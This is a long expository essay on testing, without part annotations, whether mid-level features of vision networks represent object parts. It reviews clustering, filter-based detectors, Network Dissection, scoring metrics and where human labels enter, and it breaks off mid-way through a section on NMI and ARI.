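# Judging without annotation whether a network's mid-level features capture object parts

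## Mid-level features, object parts and where labels enter

A neural network for vision is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image, and each later layer takes in the output of the one before it. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and the final layers produce the answer, such as the class of the object in the image. The activations in between, the mid-level features, are harder to describe. Many researchers suspect that some of them stand for parts of objects, such as wheels, beaks and legs. If so, a network can learn something about how a car or a bird is put together without labels marking where a wheel or a beak is.

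Researchers usually test whether mid-level features capture object parts by grouping the features of many image regions by similarity, without labels, and then comparing the groups with parts that people have marked. The score depends on the network, but also on how the researchers divided the images, how they grouped the features and what they measured. Most of the difficulty in this field lies in telling these contributions apart.

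### What a layer outputs

For one image, a layer outputs a grid of H rows and W columns, with D numbers at each position. A convolutional network slides small filters over the output of the layer below, and each of the D numbers is one filter's response at that position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes a feature for each patch using all the patches, so its output also forms a grid. For example, a 448 by 448 pixel image cut into 14 by 14 pixel patches gives a 32 by 32 grid, with several hundred numbers at each position.

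One can follow a single filter across all positions to map where it responds, or take all D numbers at a single position as a vector, called a region feature. For a larger region, such as a segment with an irregular outline, researchers usually average the vectors inside it. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) organise their survey of the literature around this choice between single filters and whole vectors, separating explanations of single neurons from those of whole layers. The case for whole vectors goes back at least to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who proposed in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* that populations of filters represent parts, and that searching filter by filter would therefore miss many of them.

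A region feature belongs to one position in the grid, but pixels from a larger area, its receptive field, can affect it. In a convolutional network, each added layer widens the receptive field by a fixed amount, and each subsampling step multiplies it. Some pixels in the field affect the feature more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which describes how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly.

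The simplest case is a one-dimensional network of n layers whose filters are two pixels wide with all weights equal to one. The influence of the pixel at position t on the output is the number of paths between them, the binomial coefficient "n choose t". With ten layers, the central pixel has 252 paths to the output and a pixel at the edge has one. As n grows, these counts approach a bell curve. For filters of width k, the curve's standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12), so the region with most of the influence widens in proportion to √n, while the theoretical field widens in proportion to n. The fraction of the field that this region covers therefore shrinks as 1/√n.

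The derivation assumes linear layers with similar weights, and the usual nonlinear steps require further assumptions. The experimental results were still close to its predictions. In a network for segmenting street scenes, the theoretical field of the top layer was 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 after, when it covered roughly 7 per cent of the theoretical area.

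This matters when someone displays the image patches in a group to see whether they look alike. Wang and colleagues found that groups from the highest pooling layer of their network seemed loose when they displayed the full theoretical patches, but tighter when they cropped the patches to the effective field, even though the features were the same. The calculation of Luo and colleagues does not apply to vision transformers, where each patch feature can draw on the whole image from the first layer.

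### What counts as a part

Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* that there is no generally accepted formal definition of a part. They start from the psychologist James Gibson's view that an object is detachable, meaning that one could at least in principle pick it up and put it elsewhere. A part, by contrast, cannot be detached without breaking the object, and it recurs across most objects of the same kind. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) require only that parts be regions humans can interpret. The working definition here combines these ideas. A semantic part is a constituent that people can name and that recurs across instances.

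That still doesn't settle how large a part is, because parts can contain other parts. A hand is part of an arm and has fingers. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a house, which consists of a roof and walls, and the walls contain windows and a door. It adds the harder case of a page of text, which can be divided into lines or into sentences, with neither division nesting inside the other.

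Someone has to choose how finely to divide objects into parts. *PartNet* (2018), a collection of annotated 3D shapes, relied on experts to write a template of parts for each category because there were no accepted rules. Several people also annotated the same subset of shapes to find where the templates were ambiguous. Its successor, *PartNeXt* (2025), used the language model GPT-4o to refine the hierarchies and draw reference pictures of the parts, which people then reviewed.

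The same problem arises with photographs. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) divides four-legged animals into head, body, feet and tail. Horns count as part of the head because only some of the animals have them, and He, Yang and colleagues concede that no rule could make all annotators draw the line between head and body in the same place. The dataset divides cars into body, tire and side mirror. Wang and colleagues defined 35 car parts for their own study, including unusual ones such as the windshield and engine hood combined. A network whose features separate headlights from grilles could therefore do well against the list of 35, but that distinction would earn it nothing against the list of three.

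Six annotated collections come up again and again in this literature:

- PASCAL-Part adds a pixel mask for each part to photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010, an older object-detection benchmark. It comes from Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), in *Detect What You Can*, who themselves used only boxes around the head, torso and legs of six kinds of animal.
- PASCAL3D+ marks keypoints on rigid objects, cars above all.
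- CUB-200-2011 consists of bird photographs with keypoints such as the throat.
- CelebA consists of photographs of faces, and its parts are facial landmarks.
- DeepFashion consists of photographs of clothed people, where the "parts" are items such as T-shirts and trousers. (A T-shirt comes off without breaking anything, so it would fail Gibson's test.)
- PartImageNet has part masks for about 24,000 images from 158 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection for image classification. The makers of *SPIN* (2024) later added 203 categories of subpart to it.

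The choice of dataset can determine the result. In *PDiscoNet*, van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) observed that grouping the features of DINO, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, worked well on the varied objects of PartImageNet but failed on CelebA. They concluded that methods in this field seem tailored to datasets with particular characteristics.

### From bird photographs to scored groups

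Most studies follow variations of one procedure, which a set of bird photographs can illustrate. The details here come from *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recent version tested on CUB-200-2011.

The simplest way to divide each photograph into regions is a 32 by 32 grid of square patches, but Rawlekar and colleagues prefer segments whose outlines follow contrast in the image. In either case, they discard the sky and the branch with a foreground mask, a map of the pixels that belong to the bird. They then run each photograph through the network DINOv2, a later member of the DINO family, keeping its weights frozen, and extract a feature for every region.

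Two features are commonly compared by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their vectors, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors' lengths do not affect it, so a strong and a weak response with the same pattern have a similarity of 1.

Then k-means divides the features into K groups, with K fixed in advance:

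1. Pick K starting centres in the space of the features. A common variant, k-means++, picks them one at a time and favours features far from the centres it already has.
2. Assign every feature to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the features assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

No round can increase the total squared distance between features and their centres, so the groups eventually stop changing, though a different starting point may lead to different groups. "Nearest" here means ordinary straight-line distance. If all features are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so both measures rank pairs of features in the same order.

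In a new photograph, each region takes the label of the most similar centre. Colouring the regions by label shows the bird in K colours, and ideally one colour covers the head in every picture. But no step so far has used part annotations, so a group might instead collect wings, dark plumage of any kind, or the bird's outline. Annotations enter only at scoring, for instance with normalized mutual information (NMI) or the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measure how well a grouping agrees with annotated parts.

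K, the number of groups, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Choudhury and colleagues call it a critical control parameter and leave it to the user, since it sets the level of detail just as an annotator's list of parts does. They used 4 for birds, while Rawlekar and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 16. Wang and colleagues began with as many groups as the layer has filters, merged similar ones, and still ended up with at least four times as many groups as annotated parts. A score therefore depends partly on how closely the method's level of detail matches the annotator's.

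Researchers were grouping image patches before they used deep features to do it. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012) looked for patches that appear in many images and stand out from the rest of the visual world. They described each patch by hand-designed counts of edge directions. Plain k-means often grouped patches that looked nothing alike, because the distance between such descriptions is a poor guide to visual similarity for medium-sized patches.

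To fix this, they used k-means only to form the initial clusters. For each cluster of at least three patches, they trained a small classifier to tell its members from patches in thousands of random photographs. They then ran the classifier on the other half of the data and took its five strongest detections as the new cluster. In practice they repeated this four or five times, swapping the halves each time. Some of the resulting clusters were object parts, such as horse legs, while others were whole plates or the corner of a train.

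They scored the clusters by purity, the share of members that belong to the same visual entity, and coverage, the number of images in which the cluster appears. Measuring purity requires entity labels, so they used the object categories of PASCAL VOC as a stand-in, but warned that this underrates clusters that look uniform but cross categories. In an informal check of 30 top clusters, people judged 73 per cent of the strongest detections visually consistent.

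Plain k-means failed for Singh and colleagues in 2012, but three years later Wang and colleagues ran k-means++ on network features and judged about 70 per cent of the groups visually tight. Some of the improvement may well come from an easier task rather than from the features, because Wang and colleagues grouped one class of object at a time, in images cropped to the object, whereas Singh and colleagues searched a mixed collection of uncropped scenes.

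### Where labels enter

Cropping and sorting by class both require someone to know what is in the picture. Human labels can enter the procedure at five points, and studies described as unsupervised differ a good deal in where they use them.

| Place | Wang and colleagues | Choudhury and colleagues | Rawlekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the network | ImageNet class labels | ImageNet class labels, removed in one experiment | None |
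| Selecting images | One object class at a time | One kind of object at a time | Separate centres for each category |
| Masking the background | Crops from annotated boxes | Annotated masks, replaced in one experiment | Masks from SAM 3, a segmentation model |
| Forming the groups | No part labels | No part labels | No part labels |
| Scoring | Keypoints and part boxes | Keypoints and part masks | Keypoints and part masks |

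Only the row on forming the groups is free of labels throughout, and in practice "unsupervised" usually means only that this step uses no labels. The word's meaning has also changed over time. Singh and colleagues remarked in a footnote that a celebrated 2003 paper with "unsupervised" in its title would count as weakly supervised by 2012. Rawlekar and colleagues have since listed Choudhury and colleagues' method as weakly supervised, although the title of that paper begins with "Unsupervised".

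Class labels don't identify parts, but training on them favors any feature that helps distinguish classes, such as the shape of a beak for telling birds apart. Selecting images of one class also limits what a group can contain. If every image shows a car, a round dark patch is probably a wheel, and an owl's eye can't end up in the same group.

The foreground mask can matter more than either. Rawlekar and colleagues report scores with and without SAM 3 masks for an earlier method by Amir and colleagues that clusters DINO patch features. On one split of PartImageNet with K = 8, ARI was 7.6 out of 100 without masks and 54.8 with them. The masked score comes from a replication, so other settings may also differ. Even so, a gap of that size is little evidence of whether the features separate a head from a body. On birds with K = 4, the gap was smaller, with ARI at 11.2 without masks and 17.9 with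 them.

Annotations can influence the reported results even when they play no part in forming the groups. Wang and colleagues formed their groups without labels, but they reported results for the layer whose groups best matched the annotated parts, and for each keypoint they picked the group that detected it best. Scoring by named concepts requires even more annotation. Network Dissection, which matches single filters to concepts, needs a comprehensive list of concepts with labelled images for each, which Lee and colleagues call difficult to obtain in general.

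Choudhury and colleagues measured how much some of these labels help. Their method trains one network to divide birds into four parts, guided by the features of a second, frozen network. With both networks pretrained on class labels and with annotated masks, it reached an NMI of 46.0 out of 100 on the foreground. The score fell to 39.7 when they replaced the frozen network with a slightly smaller one, also trained on class labels. They made this change because no label-free version of the original was available. Starting the first network from label-free weights lowered the score to 35.4, and also using a label-free frozen network lowered it to 32.3. Finally, replacing the annotated masks with ones from an unsupervised method lowered it only slightly, to 31.9.

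Training both networks without class labels thus lowered the score by 7.4 points, while changing the architecture and keeping every label lowered it by 6.3. Plain k-means on the features of the original frozen network, which was trained with class labels, scored 34.9, higher than the elaborate method scored without them.

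## Testing single filters and clusters as part detectors

If a layer represents wheels, researchers should be able to use it to find them. To test this, they compute a number from the layer at every position, such as the response of one filter or the distance between the region's feature and the centre of a cluster. They predict a wheel wherever the number passes a threshold, and compare these predictions with wheels that people have marked. This test scores one filter or cluster on one part, whereas NMI and ARI score a whole grouping.

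The usual score is average precision (AP). Precision is the fraction of predictions that are correct. A looser threshold finds more parts but also lets in more mistakes, and AP averages the precision measured each time another part is found. Suppose a set of photographs contains two wheels in total, and a wheel detector's three strongest predictions are a wheel, a door and the other wheel. Precision is 1 at the first wheel and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 0.83. When the predictions are regions or boxes rather than points, scoring also requires intersection over union (IoU), the area that prediction and annotation share divided by the area they cover together. Two regions of 100 pixels with 50 pixels in common have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33.

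The studies below, from 2015 to 2018, examined convolutional networks, mostly AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet classification contest, and the deeper VGG-16. None tested a vision transformer, so their figures describe an earlier generation of networks, but their measurement problems are more general.

### Matching filters to named concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, scored every filter of a layer against 1,197 visual concepts, of which 234 are parts. Their labelled images come from Broden, a collection that merges five earlier datasets, including PASCAL-Part, and marks most concepts pixel by pixel. The procedure for one filter is as follows:

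1. Run all the images through the frozen network and record the filter's response at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each response map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold as the filter's mask.
4. Compute the IoU of the mask with each concept, summing the shared and the combined areas over all images before dividing.
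5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the filter as a detector of that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the mask and the concept cover equal areas, about 8 per cent of each has to overlap. But a much higher threshold would rule out good detectors of common things. A mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels can't have an IoU above 0.1 with a concept that covers 5 per cent, even if the whole mask lies within the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

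They also checked the labels with human raters, who saw the 15 image patches that drew the strongest responses from each filter. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the raters had accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 filters. For these 194, they judged the automatic label descriptive 71 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for the human one. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, reports that only 16 of the 194 were part filters, while 114 responded to whole objects. The first two layers had no part filters.

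### Looking for a filter for each part

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, by Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, starts from object parts and looks for an AlexNet filter that detects each one. It uses 105 parts of 16 kinds of object from PASCAL-Part, after merging left and right versions and dropping the smallest parts. The network was trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects.

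Every local peak in a filter's response map counted as a detection, scored by its height. A detection was correct if its box overlapped the part's box with an IoU of at least 0.4. At first the box was the filter's receptive field, which in the fifth and last convolutional layer covers most of the object. With these boxes, the best filter for each part reached a mean AP of only 0.06.

To improve the filters' detections, they fitted a linear box regressor for each pair of filter and part. It predicts the part's box from the position of the filter's peak response and the nine responses around it. This raised mean AP to 0.19.

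It is doubtful how much of that is due to the filters. With the regressor, the best first-layer filters reached an AP of 0.43 for cow torsos and 0.49 for horse torsos, but without it the AP was zero for both. Since an edge filter doesn't represent torsos, the regressor had probably learned where a torso lies, and how large it is, in a picture cropped to the animal. This helps more with large parts, which may partly explain the correlation of 0.7 that the study found between a part's relative size and its AP. Wheels and heads were exceptions, with AP around 0.6 although some of them take up only about a fifth of the object.

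One filter may cover only some of the ways a part can look, so the researchers also searched for combinations with a genetic algorithm. It starts from 200 random sets of filters, favours those with the highest AP, and recombines and alters them for 100 rounds. In the fifth layer, this raised mean AP to 0.24, with about 19 filters per part. Combining the same number of filters with the best individual scores gave 0.19, no better than a single filter, because those filters tended to respond to the same views of the part. Using all 256 filters gave 0.09.

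Of the 105 parts, 34 "emerge", meaning that the best combination of filters has an AP above 0.30. The test conditions favored the network, since only detections inside each object's box counted and the network had learned to detect objects on the same photographs. If false alarms are ignored, some combination found more than half of the instances of each of 71 parts. Many filters therefore respond to many other things as well as to a part.

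Another count relied on human judgement. For each filter and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten images with the strongest responses and named a concept if at least seven of them shared it. On average, 7 per cent of the filters matched a semantic part of a given kind of object, 3 per cent matched background such as grass, and 10 per cent matched something else, often a colour or a piece of a part. Most of the remaining filters had no identifiable concept. One filter matched wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

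By this standard, 59 of the annotated parts emerged, up from 34, along with 29 that PASCAL-Part doesn't list, such as a bicycle's spokes and a horse's belly. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher count to judging filters by only ten images. A filter can look like a clean wheel detector in its ten strongest responses and still respond less strongly to many other things. The researchers suspect that earlier claims about part filters rested on this kind of inspection.

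The few part filters have a disproportionate influence on the network's object recognition. To measure a filter's influence on recognizing cars, for example, the researchers set its responses to zero and recorded how far the score for "car" fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 filters clearly influenced the recognition of any one kind of object. The average score was 69.2 with all filters intact. Removing those 9 lowered it by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. Of the influential filters, 40 per cent matched a semantic part.

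The two methods rank training data differently. For the fifth layer of AlexNet, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues obtained a mean AP of 0.23 after training on ImageNet and 0.18 after training on scenes. Bau and colleagues found more detectors in scene-trained networks than in ImageNet-trained ones. The results are compatible, because Network Dissection counts objects, materials, textures and colours as well as parts, and scenes contain many objects. A total count of concepts is therefore a poor substitute for a test on parts.

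### What a rotation changes

Testing filters one at a time assumes that each part has its own filter. Each filter is one axis of the feature space, but a part could instead correspond to a direction between axes.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. They took the 256 responses at each position in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet and applied a random rotation Q, so that each new "filter" was a mixture of all the old ones. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated output is r = Qf(x), and g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same answers as before, so the rotation loses no information. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and partial rotations caused smaller falls.

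Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. When they retrained the upper layers of a scene network, accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original features and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

This is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with single filters, since random directions would otherwise have done just as well. The measure also needs caution, because two networks with identical behaviour can have very different filter scores. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the responses in each layer during training, may have a similar effect. It left accuracy almost unchanged (50.5 per cent, against 50.0) but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes freely as it learns.

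Inspecting patches alone would have missed some of the change. For heads, the strongest patches of a random mixture of filters looked highly consistent, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed that the mixture was a worse detector than the original filter.

A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so k-means puts every feature in the same cluster as before if the starting centres rotate along with the features. The rotation that removes four fifths of the filter detectors would therefore leave a cluster's score unchanged.

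### Why a cluster can succeed where filters fail

A layer with two filters is enough to show the difference between single filters and clusters. Suppose the region feature is (3, 3) on a wheel, (3, 0) on a lamp and (0, 3) on a window. A wheel in shadow produces the same pattern more weakly, say (1, 1). Scaling every feature to length 1 turns the wheel feature into about (0.71, 0.71), which we take as the centre of a cluster.

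| Region | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Distance to the wheel centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wheel in shadow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Window | 0 | 3 | 0.77 |

Filter 1 doesn't distinguish a wheel from a lamp, and Filter 2 doesn't distinguish a wheel from a window. Both rank the wheel in shadow below one of the wrong objects. Any distance threshold below 0.77 selects both wheels and nothing else.

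Without scaling, the distance from the bright wheel is 2.83 for the wheel in shadow and 3 for the lamp, so the two are nearly impossible to separate.

The genetic search of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues would not have solved this example. They pooled the detections of the chosen filters, so a combination of Filters 1 and 2 would report every wheel, lamp and window. Pooling helps when one filter responds to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, but not when two filters must respond together to indicate a wheel. Their modest count of 34 parts is therefore weak evidence about parts that the layer encodes as joint patterns.

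### Clusters of VGG-16 features

In 2015, Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet images, using six kinds of vehicle from PASCAL3D+: cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains. They resized each cropped vehicle so that its shorter side was 224 pixels, collected region features from several layers and scaled them to length 1. Most of their results concern the fourth pooling layer, which has 512 filters, so they started with 512 clusters for each kind of vehicle.

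A follow-up paper, *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), describes the rule for merging similar clusters, which relies on the Davies–Bouldin index. For each pair of clusters, the researchers calculated a ratio by adding the clusters' average spreads around their centres and dividing by the distance between the centres. A cluster's index is its highest ratio with any other cluster. If two clusters each have a spread of 0.2, their ratio is 0.8 when their centres are 0.5 apart and 0.4 when they are 1 apart. A high index therefore indicates overlap, and the researchers merged clusters until the index fell below a threshold. The number of clusters left ranged from 176 for cars to 257 for motorbikes.

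To use a cluster as a detector, they measured the distance from its centre to the feature at every position. When several nearby positions matched, they kept only the one whose feature was closest to the centre. They counted a detection as correct if it lay within 56 pixels of the annotated point. For each keypoint, they reported the AP of the best cluster, the best single filter and a linear classifier trained with keypoint labels on the same layer's features.

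PASCAL3D+ has only about ten keypoints per vehicle, which leaves most clusters with nothing to match. The researchers therefore annotated about 10,000 of its images more densely and called the result ImageNetPart. Annotators drew boxes around parts with the help of a one-sentence description and some example images. The parts depend partly on viewpoint, so that the tip of an aeroplane's wing pointing left is a part of its own. (The 2017 follow-up uses the name VehicleSemanticParts and reports the same AP figures for single filters and clusters.)

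| Vehicle | Keypoints: best filter | Keypoints: best cluster | Keypoints: supervised classifier | Dense parts: best filter | Dense parts: best cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | .38 | .45 | .58 | .36 | .53 |
| Bicycle | .40 | .50 | .57 | .75 | .83 |
| Motorbike | .35 | .45 | .56 | .53 | .67 |
| Bus | .42 | .49 | .68 | .43 | .53 |
| Train | .25 | .30 | .49 | .23 | .39 |
| Aeroplane | .26 | .30 | .53 | .28 | .37 |

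The best cluster had a higher mean AP than the best filter for every vehicle on both sets of annotations. But filters did better on the rear windows of cars (.30 against .27) and on 3 of the 17 dense aeroplane parts. The supervised classifier outperformed both in every case, so the layer holds information about the keypoints that no single cluster captures.

Scores varied widely between parts. On car keypoints, the best cluster scored .92 for wheels and .18 for the side of the car. On the 35 dense car parts, clusters scored above .90 on nine and averaged about .39 on the other 26. Filters averaged about .79 on those nine parts and .21 on the 26. Most of the clusters' advantage therefore comes from parts that they still detect rather poorly.

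In further tests on car keypoints, AP before merging rises slowly with the number of clusters, from .40 with 64 clusters to .45 with 256 and .48 with 512. AP for wheels hardly changes (.93 with 64, .94 with 512), but it rises from .29 to .53 for headlights and from .17 to .36 for rear lights. With only 64 clusters, both kinds of light score below the best single filter, presumably because they share a cluster with something else. Merging the 512 clusters down to 176 gives an AP of .45, the same as 256 unmerged clusters.

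The choice of layer affects the scores for individual parts more than the average score. The average was .45 at the fourth pooling layer and .47 at the fifth, but the score for wheels fell from .92 to .83 while the score for windshields rose from .51 to .61. Wang and colleagues conclude that each layer suits parts of a certain size. Headlights don't quite fit this explanation, because they are small but their score rose from .41 to .55. The third layer did worse, which the researchers attribute to receptive fields too small to cover a whole part.

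They call scaling the features to length 1 critical for clusters, but it made almost no difference to single filters (.38 without it, .37 with it). They take this as a sign that the pattern of responses, rather than their overall strength, carries the visual information.

Viewpoint mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues divided the test images into five views, from front to rear, and reported the best view for each keypoint, scores rose from .45 to .67 for clusters, from .38 to .58 for filters and from .58 to .78 for the supervised classifier. Picking the best of five views would raise the scores somewhat even if viewpoint had no effect. But many clusters visibly contained only one view, so a cluster of "wheels" may contain only wheels seen from the side. The researchers concluded that the network's features are not invariant to viewpoint.

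### Choosing the best cluster with the labels in hand

The researchers chose the best of some 200 clusters after seeing the annotations, and with that many candidates, something will match by luck. If 200 equally useless detectors differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of .02 in AP, we would expect the best to score about .055 above the average.

However, the advantage of clusters over filters on this network looks real. The objection doesn't explain it, because the researchers chose the best filter in the same way. Chance should slightly favour the filters, since the best filter came from 512 candidates and the best car cluster from 176. The gap is wider in the fairest comparison, where 512 filters scored .38 and 512 unmerged clusters scored .48. Even 64 clusters scored .40.

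The selection does undermine the absolute AP values. An AP of .45 means that someone who already knows where the wheels are can find a cluster that detects them about that well, but not that the clusters together divide the car into its parts.

The tolerance of 56 pixels also makes chance hits common. A circle of that radius covers about 9,850 pixels, a fifth of a 224 by 224 crop, so a random guess would hit a central keypoint about one time in five. In a crop twice as wide, it would hit about one time in ten. Scores such as .18 for the side of a car may therefore be little better than chance. The study compared clusters with filters and with a supervised classifier, but not with random centres or an untrained network. Either comparison would have shown how much of the score comes from the crops and the tolerance alone.

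### What the other clusters respond to

Cars have 176 clusters but only 35 parts, so reporting one cluster per part leaves out most of the clusters. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for the part that each cluster detects best. Many clusters had a low AP on their best part, but the scores rose considerably when the researchers matched each cluster to a set of two, three or four parts, with a penalty for missing any of them. The parts in a set often looked alike, such as the side and front windows of a car. The test doesn't show whether the network fails to distinguish these parts at this layer or k-means joined features that the network keeps separate.

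Some of the rise was inevitable, because the best set is chosen from 59,500 combinations of two, three or four parts, while the best single part is chosen from only 35. Counting more places as correct also raises AP, even for a detector that responds at random. The windows and other look-alike parts are therefore better evidence than the shift in scores.

Other clusters matched background, even though the images were crops around the object. Some aeroplane clusters collected sky, and some train clusters collected railway tracks. A few clusters had no evident meaning. Often, several clusters responded to different regions of the same part, such as the upper and lower halves of a wheel. Each of these half-wheel clusters would count as an imprecise wheel detector if scored against an annotator's list of parts.

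In the 2017 follow-up, Wang and colleagues drew negative examples from all over the same vehicle, so when a cluster was tested as a detector of front windows, its responses to other windows counted as errors. If the negatives were random patches from other scenes, a cluster that collects every kind of car window would look like an excellent detector of front windows.

### A stricter measure and a vote among clusters

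In 2017 Wang and colleagues also replaced the 56-pixel tolerance with the stricter standard used in object detection. The predicted box, 100 by 100 pixels, had to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the part's box, and duplicate detections counted as errors. If two boxes of this size are offset sideways by d pixels, their IoU is (100 − d)/(100 + d), so the largest offset allowed is 33 pixels. An offset of 56 pixels would give an IoU of 0.28.

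On car parts, the best cluster scored .53 under the looser rule but .28 under the stricter one, even though the researchers supplied the object's correct scale for the stricter test. Averaged over the six vehicles, the best cluster scored .31 and a supervised classifier scored .40. When the method also had to work out the scale, these averages fell to .16 and .26, respectively. The network was the same under both rules, yet the drop for cars was larger than the gap between filters and clusters in the original study.

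The researchers then combined clusters, selecting 45 for each part. From annotated examples, they learned where each cluster tends to respond relative to the part. A cluster for the top of a wheel, for example, should respond slightly above the wheel's centre. They also compared how often a given distance to the cluster's centre occurs near the part and away from it. The cluster's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies. If the distance is eight times as common near wheels as elsewhere, the evidence is log 8, or about 2.1. Each cluster's vote is a weighted sum of its evidence and a term for the relative position. The part's score is the sum of these votes, with negative votes counted as zero because an object in front of the car may be hiding the wheel.

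Voting raised mean AP from .31 to .60 when the scale was known. When the scale was unknown, it reached .53, close to the .56 of Faster R-CNN, a full detection network trained on the same parts. With 20 clusters instead of 45, performance fell by only 3 per cent. When other objects partly covered the vehicles, voting scored slightly higher on average than Faster R-CNN (.38 against .35 with light occlusion).

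Together, the clusters clearly carry a good deal of information about parts. But the votes rely on part labels, and some come from clusters well outside the part, as when a cluster that responds to wheels votes for a front window above the wheel. A high score for the combination therefore doesn't show that any one cluster represents the window.

In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues relate the contrast between filters and clusters to an old debate in neuroscience. Horace Barlow held that a few cells, or even one, may respond to a given thing, while Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found evidence that populations of cells encode information jointly. In an artificial network, one can convert a joint code into single responses by using the cluster centres as the weights of an added layer. Each cluster then has its own filter, which responds to what was a pattern across 512 filters. The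 researchers built such a layer, with a soft assignment to clusters in place of k-means, and obtained similar detection results. A finding that no single filter corresponds to a part therefore applies only to the layer tested and the axes used to describe its responses.

### Splitting a filter into part patterns

Clusters combine the responses of many filters. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) instead separated the responses of single filters. They assumed that one filter may respond to several parts, such as a horse's head and neck, and that position can help to distinguish them. Network Dissection captures little of this mixture because it keeps only the top 0.5 per cent of responses.

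Without using part annotations, their method builds a graph whose nodes are part patterns. Each filter has several nodes, and edges link each node to nodes in the layer above that respond together with it and keep a stable position relative to it. The method works down from the top layer. Suppose a pattern for a horse's face lies at (100, 50) in one image, and a lower-layer pattern usually sits 10 pixels to its left and 40 below. The lower pattern is then most likely to be near (90, 90), and the probability falls off around that point along a bell curve. The method models the peaks in a filter's response map as a mixture of such patterns plus a noise component, and alternates between assigning peaks to patterns and adjusting the patterns' positions and links.

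Zhang and colleagues proposed a measure called location instability to check whether a node always marks the same part. They reasoned that if it does, its distance from an annotated landmark should vary little from image to image. If a node lies 19, 20 and 21 pixels from a landmark on a horse's head in three images, the standard deviation of these distances is 0.8 pixels. For a node at 5, 40 and 70 pixels, it is about 27 pixels, which suggests that the node marks different parts in different images.

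This measure is appealing because it doesn't require annotating the node's own part. A pattern for the horse's cheek, which few datasets label, can still score well because its distance from the head is steady. However, people still have to mark the landmarks.

Checking whether distances stay steady can also wrongly reject a part detector or wrongly accept one. When a horse lowers its head to graze, the distance from hoof to head changes, so a pattern that consistently detects the hoof looks unstable if the head is the landmark. If all the horses are standing and fill their crops in the same way, a pattern that always detects the grass just below a hoof can be as stable as one that detects the hoof.

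## Measuring how far clusters overlap annotated parts

A detector score measures one cluster at a time. If a method divides every bird into six clusters, researchers also want to know how well the six together separate the head, body and tail.

Pairing each cluster with one part and computing the IoU of every pair works badly when the clusters are finer than the annotation. If two clusters cover the upper and lower halves of a wheel, like some of those that Wang and colleagues found, only one of them can pair with the annotated wheel, and the other counts as an error. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk found such a split in photographs of motorbikes (*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, 2018). Hung, Jampani and colleagues decided against scoring their parts by IoU on PASCAL-Part because a consistent set of parts need not match the annotator's (*SCOPS*, 2019).

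Most studies now use NMI and ARI, which compare two groupings as wholes and allow K to differ from the number of annotated parts.

### Two ways to compare groupings

Both scores start from a table of counts for N annotated locations, taken from all the photographs. Let aᵢ be the number of locations in group i, bⱼ the number in part j, and nᵢⱼ the number in both. The table covers the whole dataset, so a group that marks heads in one photograph and tails in the next scores badly, as *PDiscoNet* points out.

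The entropy of a grouping U measures how uncertain we are about the group of a randomly chosen location:

H(U) = −Σᵢ (aᵢ/N) ln(aᵢ/N)

The mutual information of the grouping U and the annotation V measures how much of the uncertainty about a location's part disappears once we know its group:

I(U,V) = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/N) ln(N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ))

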